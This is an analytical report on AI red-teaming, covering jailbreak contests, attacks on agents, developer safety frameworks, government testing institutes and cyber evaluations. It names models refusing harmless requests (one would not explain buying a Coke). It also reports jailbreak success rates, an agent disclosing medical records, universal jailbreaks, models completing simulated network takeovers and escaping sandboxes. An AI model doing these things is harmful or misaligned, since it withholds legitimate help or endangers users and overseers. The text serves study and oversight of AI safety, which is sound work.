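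Participants worked in fifty-minute sessions and chose from a list of challenges. In one, they had to get a model to claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's licence. The organisers wanted a wider range of testers than companies usually hire, and SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes one visitor from Oklahoma who wanted to see how students there might use chatbots in the state's conflicts over the teaching of history, which an AI company's security team would be unlikely to think of.

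The participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. They submitted 2,702 of their attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports success rates of 76 per cent for faulty mathematics, 61 per cent for false geography and 45 per cent for false legal information. It was harder to get the chatbots to break their own rules.

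Participants submitted roughly one attempt for every six conversations, presumably those they thought had worked, so the 76 per cent is the share of claimed mathematical errors that the judges accepted. The models' actual error rate in mathematics was probably much lower. The contest also favoured what a newcomer could achieve in fifty minutes.

Alan Mislove, an official at the science office, was more confident. While the organisers were still analysing the results, Mislove (2023) wrote in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the event had demonstrated that outside red-teaming could be effective at finding new AI risks. The event had shown that thousands of people would take part, but whether it made the models safer depended on what the companies did with the data, which they had not yet received.

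### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made red-teaming, previously a matter of promises, part of federal policy. Feffer and colleagues count eight mentions of the term in the order, which defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testing is often done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, and the flaws can include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

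The order also required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the federal government about it and hand over the results of its red-team tests. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading product for training AI, would need about 290 days to reach that threshold if each performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude guide to danger. Good elicitation can make up for less training, so a model trained well below the threshold could be as capable in use as one above it. Developers, like New York's employers, also had to disclose their results but did not have to reach any particular result.

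President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. He could do this alone because Congress had never written the duty into a statute.

### The charge of "security theater"

OpenAI was uneasy about the term "red team" before the White House adopted it. In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, the company said it was using the term for simplicity and was working on clearer ones, partly "to avoid false assurances". Feffer and colleagues criticized the term at greater length in January 2024. They compared six exercises, among them DEF CON 31, the GPT-4 tests and Ganguli's crowdwork, and surveyed 104 research papers.

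The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some teams consisted of chosen experts, some of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some of language models. Two of the expert exercises ran for six or seven months, while crowdworkers and conference visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some developers named a specific danger in advance, but more asked testers to look for harm in general. Actual examples were published from only half of the exercises, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them.

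The Executive Order's definition did not resolve these differences. It left open which risks a red team should cover, who should belong to it, what resources it should have, and what should happen to its findings. A fifty-minute contest and a six-month programme with specialists would both have met the definition. Feffer and colleagues therefore concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

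They also found that researchers had concentrated on the wrong harms. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as violent images, and 19 only with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaks of private data. Too much attention to disputed outputs can make models refuse harmless requests. One model described in the literature would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

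All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model. The tests may still have been useful, since developers may have fixed the problems before release. Outsiders could seldom check, because developers often gave few details of their fixes and had no standard way to report improvements. Responsibility for stopping a release was also badly divided. An internal team may hesitate to recommend that its employer cancel a product, and an outside team usually has no power to enforce such a recommendation.

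Feffer and colleagues objected to how much weight companies and regulators put on red-teaming, but they did not want developers to stop doing it. They noted that in every case it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The evidence supports their objection, because a list of discovered flaws shows that flaws exist but gives little indication of how many remain.

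*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that AI testers mostly look for technical flaws in a single model, although red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan. Microsoft's testers try to cover more. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), they imitate real attacks on complete products and start each operation from a common scheme of threats, which addresses at least the complaint about vague goals.

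### Contests for agents and the search for a common method

The organisers of the DEF CON contest changed their approach in 2024, giving participants a single model and asking for flaws that its model card did not mention. Everyone used Inspect, an open-source testing framework from AISI, then called the UK's AI Safety Institute. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the event less flashy and more procedural than its predecessor. The 2024 contest was also more useful as a test, because participants had to show that a documented claim about the model was wrong or incomplete, which is easier to judge than whether a reply is "bad".

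By 2025 red-teamers were also targeting agents, which can take harmful actions as well as produce harmful text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in which people competed for money on an online platform, Gray Swan Arena, to make agents break their operators' rules. In one example, an assistant discloses another patient's medical records, the kind of harm that Feffer and colleagues thought researchers had neglected. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

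That is a success rate of about 3 per cent. At 3.3 per cent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that reads thousands of emails or web pages a day quickly gives attackers that many opportunities.

A smaller contest in September 2025 produced figures that look far worse. HackerOne and Hack The Box, two companies that run security testing and training, set eleven challenges over ten days. Of 504 people who registered, 217 took part, as Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025). About 98 per cent of them solved the introductory challenge and about 34 per cent the final one, which had several layers of defence. A player needed only one success to solve a challenge, however many attempts had failed before it. The percentages from the five large exercises described so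 far all count different things:

| Exercise | Scale | Reported success | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written questions, 2022 | 500,000 questions | 3.7% | Answers that a classifier flagged as offensive |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 38,961 attacks | about 35% | Attacks that the attackers themselves rated successful |
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,702 submissions | 45 to 76% on three topics | Submitted attempts that judges accepted |
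| Agent challenge, 2025 | 1.8 million attacks | about 3% | All attacks submitted |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, 2025 | 217 active players | 34 to 98% on two challenges | Players who eventually solved the challenge |

These numbers don't show whether models became safer between 2022 and 2025. To find out, testers would have to run the same attacks on old and new models, with the same budget and the same judges. The agent challenge took a step towards this by using participants' attacks to build a reusable benchmark, though a developer can train its next model to resist a known set of attacks.

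Standards for red-teaming have developed more slowly. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for any red-team exercise. Beforehand, organisers should state which version of the model they will test, against which threat, and what will count as success. Afterwards, they should report what the exercise cost, who will fix the problems, and how anyone will check the fixes. The Executive Order had directed federal agencies to write guidance, and in July 2024 NIST published a profile of its risk framework for generative AI. The profile, which is voluntary, distinguishes red teams by who is in them.

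*GPT-Red* (2026) builds on Perez and colleagues' idea of automated red-teaming by using self-play, a form of training in which models improve by competing against each other. A program can repeat the same test on every new model, which makes models easier to compare, but people still have to decide what counts as harm.

### Protection for uninvited testers

The testers in all these exercises had permission. Someone who tests a commercial model without permission usually has to break the developer's terms of service, because checking whether a model will help with a forbidden request means making the request. The company may then close the account or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these terms discourage good-faith research along with misuse.

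Researchers asked the major developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect people who do safety research in the public interest from legal action, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical promise may matter more in daily work, since a suspension can end a project overnight without any legal action. It is also harder to keep, because a company monitoring for dangerous requests sees the same messages from researchers as from criminals, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher.

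A university or another intermediary could vouch for testers in advance. This would make the technical promise easier to keep, but independent people without an institution, who were well represented at DEF CON, might find it harder to qualify. The developers would still write the terms. Longpre and colleagues proposed a voluntary commitment, which a company can withdraw as easily as a president can revoke an executive order.

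## 2023 to 2026: developers tie their own rules to capability tests

A developer that ran a red-team exercise in 2022 or 2023 could choose whether and how to act on the findings. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers decide in advance how to respond to a worrying test result. The group of 21 included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that soon wrote the best-known policies of this kind.

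The group was concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine capabilities that could contribute, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and spreading to new computers without permission. It said developers should test smaller models before a large training run, then test the new model at intervals during the run and before and after release. They might also need to test a model before their own engineers use it, because a coding assistant could plant hidden flaws in the company's software.

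Shevlane and colleagues also warned that, under their proposal, a company that drops models for failing a test may end up, even unintentionally, training models that pass the test without being safer. They compared doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker programmed diesel engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. One precaution is to keep some tests private.

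### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the general form of these policies as an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment if it needs more time. The purpose, according to the paper, is to prepare for serious risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. A company that expects dangerous models only in the distant future gives up little by accepting such a rule, and one that expects them soon has reason to want it. The weakness is that a company makes the promise before it knows how much it will have to give up to keep it.

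Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own level.

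METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies. All twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, but only eight state conditions for halting development, and only seven deal with elicitation. The four without halting conditions are from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments.

### How the three best-known frameworks differ

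| | Anthropic, 2025 version | OpenAI, 2025 version | Google DeepMind, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, each requiring a numbered "AI Safety Level" of protection | "High" and "Critical" | "Tracked" and "Critical" capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds for the critical ones |
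| Main occasion for testing | A fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of other improvements | Before the release of every frontier model | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after material gains in capability |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance bodies |

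The companies disagree about which dangers their frameworks should cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, which its first version had covered, while Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. That requirement is sensible for a policy that depends on tests, but it means some serious dangers are tracked less closely. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information.

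The developers' rules also differ on what must happen before release. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse to be ready before outsiders get a model that reaches its High capability level, and at the Critical level safeguards must also protect the development process. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, though the company must protect the model from theft earlier. A check at release comes too late if a model can do damage from inside the developer's laboratory, as happened in the incidents of July 2026.

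None of the three uses a test score alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, preset scores on automated tests indicate a possible crossing. A Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, may ask for deeper studies with outside experts, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, takes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower "tracked" levels added in April 2026 but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement.

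Both companies' rules also take rivals' releases into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind counts the availability of similar, poorly protected models as evidence that its own release would add little risk. Either argument may be correct for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. This is presumably why OpenAI attached conditions.

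### Biological weapons

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as chatbots improve. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is significant help to people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Both companies test for this through proxies. For example, OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of each stage of creating a threat, from the first idea to the threat's release, using a version of the model that rarely refuses.

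Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The system card described a small controlled trial in which participants without specialist training drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on average, about 2.5 times the 25 per cent scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied its Level 3 protections for the first time. These included classifiers that detect and block help with such weapons, rewards for people who found ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

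In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The best evidence on actual laboratory work came later, from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

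These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. At the upper end, the models would have doubled the success rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, but this too could be due to chance.

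The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most novices into competent virologists. It also casts doubt on using written plans as a proxy for laboratory performance, since participants may write a much better plan with a model's help and still fail in the laboratory. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, which could matter if many people tried, and its results do not apply to the stronger models released since.

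### Why "cannot rule out" became enough

In biology, tests mostly served to rule out dangerous capabilities, whereas the if-then formula suggests that a test will one day show that a model has capability X. As long as models failed easy proxies, such as questions about laboratory problems, a developer could infer that they were not dangerous. When a model passed, the developer could no longer infer this, but the result did not prove that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

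A developer could wait for better evidence, but a laboratory trial takes months. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, OpenAI had moved on from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.3-Codex. Waiting is also risky, because a missing filter could contribute to a mass killing, whereas an unnecessary one annoys some biologists and uses some computing power. If the safeguards are not too burdensome, it is reasonable to apply them before the doubt is resolved.

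The wording suits companies as well, because it lets them add safeguards and keep selling a product without declaring it dangerous. But a threshold becomes much less useful once a developer cannot rule out the capability in one model. The developer will rarely be able to rule it out in a stronger successor, so the result doesn't show how much more dangerous the successor is. From then on, tests of the safeguards are more informative.

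Cybersecurity is different because testers can check directly whether an attack works. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI replaced this statement with a definite finding 25 days later.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic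 argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work. Risk reports present Anthropic's argument and evidence about how much risk its models pose, and outsiders review some of these reports. The reports are more informative than a threshold, which shows whether one model has crossed a line, because Anthropic has to explain why the remaining danger is acceptable. However, a report doesn't oblige the company to stop.

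Some of the roadmap's goals are more demanding than others. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of them, by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are easy to verify, but an outsider can't tell from either whether a model became safer. Later that month the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

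GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, defends the change on balance in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow, but adds that the outcome depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

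GovAI is right that a promise Anthropic would not have kept offered false assurance. But such a promise is only useful if the developer keeps it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition increased. Employees and legislators therefore have reason to discount similar promises from other developers.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI defines a model's cybersecurity capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

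OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the answers might have leaked into training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are much more direct evidence than anything available for biology, though OpenAI ran the tests and judged the outcome itself.

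For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused only part of its development, stopping some training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training runs for longer while smaller-scale work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The company said its new controls would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing cost of some training.

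OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in one post, it declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, which began on 3 September. OpenAI therefore considered the condition for lifting a halt already met when it issued the formal rating. This order is defensible because the company had begun acting on suspicion weeks earlier. But the 2025 framework had left the Critical standard to be written later, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August. Outsiders therefore had no earlier published standard for judging Astra's safeguards.

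Access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities depends on how far OpenAI trusts the user. A small group of testers got them first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, the model refuses such work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also check requests and answers, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse, which makes the remaining 8.5 per cent less alarming. Even with a Critical rating, OpenAI restricted Astra's abilities rather than withholding the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable it had ever broadly deployed.

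### Safety cases

If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer needs an argument that its precautions will work, because further capability tests cannot justify continuing to develop or deploy the model. Engineers call this argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing and deploying AI models. Google DeepMind now requires one when it assesses the remaining risk of a model that has reached a critical capability level.

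OpenAI adopted safety cases after the summer of 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company said that it had introduced them and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model needs one safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release.

A case for continuing a training run might start with the claim that the model cannot harm outside systems. One supporting argument would be that the training computers are not connected to the internet. The evidence could include attempts by other models to break out, which OpenAI says it runs continuously with teams of its strongest models. A reviewer could ask whether those models tried as hard as the new one might, and whether monitors would notice an escape in time. If there were no good answers, the run should stop, even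 if nobody had proved the model dangerous.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas capability thresholds did so only after a model had come close to a threshold. It works only if someone can reject a bad argument. According to OpenAI's post, its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so the new process still leaves much to the company's discretion.

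### Companies as authors and judges of their own rules

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why critics object to this discretion. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these were required only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

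The framework gives some support to both sides. Its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the adjoining list of required safeguards contains no such condition. A court or regulator would normally settle such an ambiguity, but in this case the company that had to follow the rule decided what it meant.

Companies can also change the rules at convenient moments. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic revised its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, less than five months after version 3.0. The people who apply the rules can change as well. OpenAI's first framework put a dedicated Preparedness team in charge of the technical work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company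 divided this work among existing teams in August 2026, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but no single team now covers all the risks.

The companies answer that the science is too young for fixed rules. Google DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially" as understanding improves, and argues that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI points out that its board can overrule management, that employees have a procedure for reporting violations, and that it has slowed its own work. These replies are partly persuasive, because a rule fixed in 2023 would probably have missed dangers that later testing revealed, and OpenAI lost time and money in the August pause, which no law required.

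Still, the need to revise a rule does not explain why the company itself should approve the revision. Aircraft makers also know their products better than regulators do, but they need outside certification. Legislators have begun to build on the companies' policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new requirements in California and the European Union. A law that holds a company to its published policy gives it more reason to keep its promises, but can also encourage it to promise less.

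## 2023 to 2026: governments set up institutes to test models

The developers that wrote these policies also ran most of the tests behind them. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said in October 2023 that the country should not rely on AI companies to mark their own homework. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, particularly about weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as areas where government testers have deep expertise. A government that learns early what a model can do also has time to warn banks, hospitals and power companies before the public gets access.

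### The summits

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that developers had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and did not settle what would happen if a government tester found something alarming.

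The UK and the United States both announced testing institutes around the time of the summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in an international network, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India a year later had broader agendas, and neither the UK nor the United States signed the Paris declaration. The institutes continued to do most of the practical work on testing.

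### A testing body without legal powers

The UK institute, AISI, still described itself in October 2026 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry rather than an independent regulator. It studies what advanced AI can do, develops and tests precautions, and advises policymakers. AISI says it had begun testing models before their release by February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by May. It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Some of its leaders used to work for companies whose models it tests. According to AISI, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI.

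In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that sets the prompts and tools the model gets, and a scorer that marks the result. Someone who doubts a result can rerun the test with the same code, or change one part and see whether the score changes. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests and a tool for searching the long records that agents produce. In 2026 it released optstop, which lowers the cost of repeated runs by stopping a test where the estimate is already precise enough.

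On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and states that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a US research group, criticised the turn towards defence and national security, where it thinks frontier models themselves create serious risks.

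Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its later publications partly support this. AISI has since studied emotional dependence on chatbots, political persuasion and workers' productivity, none of which is a security matter in the narrow sense. The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. This was more awkward, because it made the government a prospective customer of a company whose models it tested.

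No UK law requires developers to give AISI their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did so in the institute's first year, according to AISI. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A hospital regulator can control how a hospital uses a chatbot, but not whether the developer releases the underlying model.

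An institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to be discreet. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until December 2025 it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. The trends report does not name the models or developers behind its results, so readers can learn that some products have much weaker safeguards than others, but not which products those are.

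AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download their parameters. Kyle's department promised in February 2025 that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But unless the developer cooperates, AISI can test an open model only after its release, when nobody can recall the copies.

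### "The Last Ones" in detail

AISI began by asking chatbots questions about hacking, moved on to puzzles with hidden flags, and then built simulated networks. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company, the model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it. It must move from machine to machine, using information from one step to reach the next. AISI records how many steps the model completes as it uses more tokens, with up to 100 million allowed per attempt in April 2026.

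Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in its first ten attempts and reached the end in three of them. Those three accounted for 96 of the roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older model's average. The main change was that some attempts got past whatever had stopped the rest and continued to full control of the network.

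An average can therefore hide how often a model takes over the network, which is what matters most to a defender. A model that always stops at step 22 never does, but another with the same average could finish three times in ten, which would make it dangerous. The scores were also still rising when the tokens ran out, so they are lower limits on what the models can do.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, or 3 of 10 according to a later AISI post, a difference that hardly matters with so few runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and also completed the second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. A regulator that tests a model only when it gets a new name could miss an improvement like this.

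The setting leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The network has no defenders, its alarms have no consequences, and it lacks many common defensive tools. The attacker also does not have to break in from outside. Suppose defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. An attacker who made no technical mistakes would then get through undetected only 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32). The 5 per cent is invented, and a model told to avoid detection might behave more carefully. But the success rate in an undefended network overstates how often a model would succeed in a well-monitored one.

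AISI said in April that tests without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It is building networks with live monitoring and staged responses to an intrusion.

### Faster progress on cyber tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning work for someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later they completed about 50 per cent. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

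To put these results on one scale, AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert, and then the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year.

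The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly robust but imprecise. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI dropped any single model from the data. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements of software tasks, which strengthens the evidence for the estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. AISI could not determine whether a faster trend had begun, because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

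Some of the improvement comes from the software around a model. AISI's researchers raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on prompts and tools. Their best set-up matched the ordinary one's success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens. Attackers can make such improvements to a model months after it passed its tests.

AISI acknowledges that its results may understate what models can do, since it often cannot fine-tune them and does not always build custom software for them. It has also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A government that wants reliable results must therefore keep increasing its testing budget as models improve.

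The biology results in the trends report are harder to interpret. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, a 10 per cent success rate in the internet group would imply a rate of about 34 per cent in the group with models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models did no better overall in the laboratory, which is a reason not to assume that someone with a feasible plan could produce the virus. AISI also found that novices who consulted a model more during laboratory work were more likely to succeed, but this may be because the most motivated participants did more of everything.

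### Safeguards that take longer to break

AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have examined. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and get answers about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to do the same with a system released six months later. AISI describes this as a fortyfold difference in effort.

The comparison is encouraging, but it does not mean that safeguards in general became forty times stronger. The first system was broken with an attack that was already public, so its developer had neglected a known weakness, while breaking the second required a new attack. Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other topics, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

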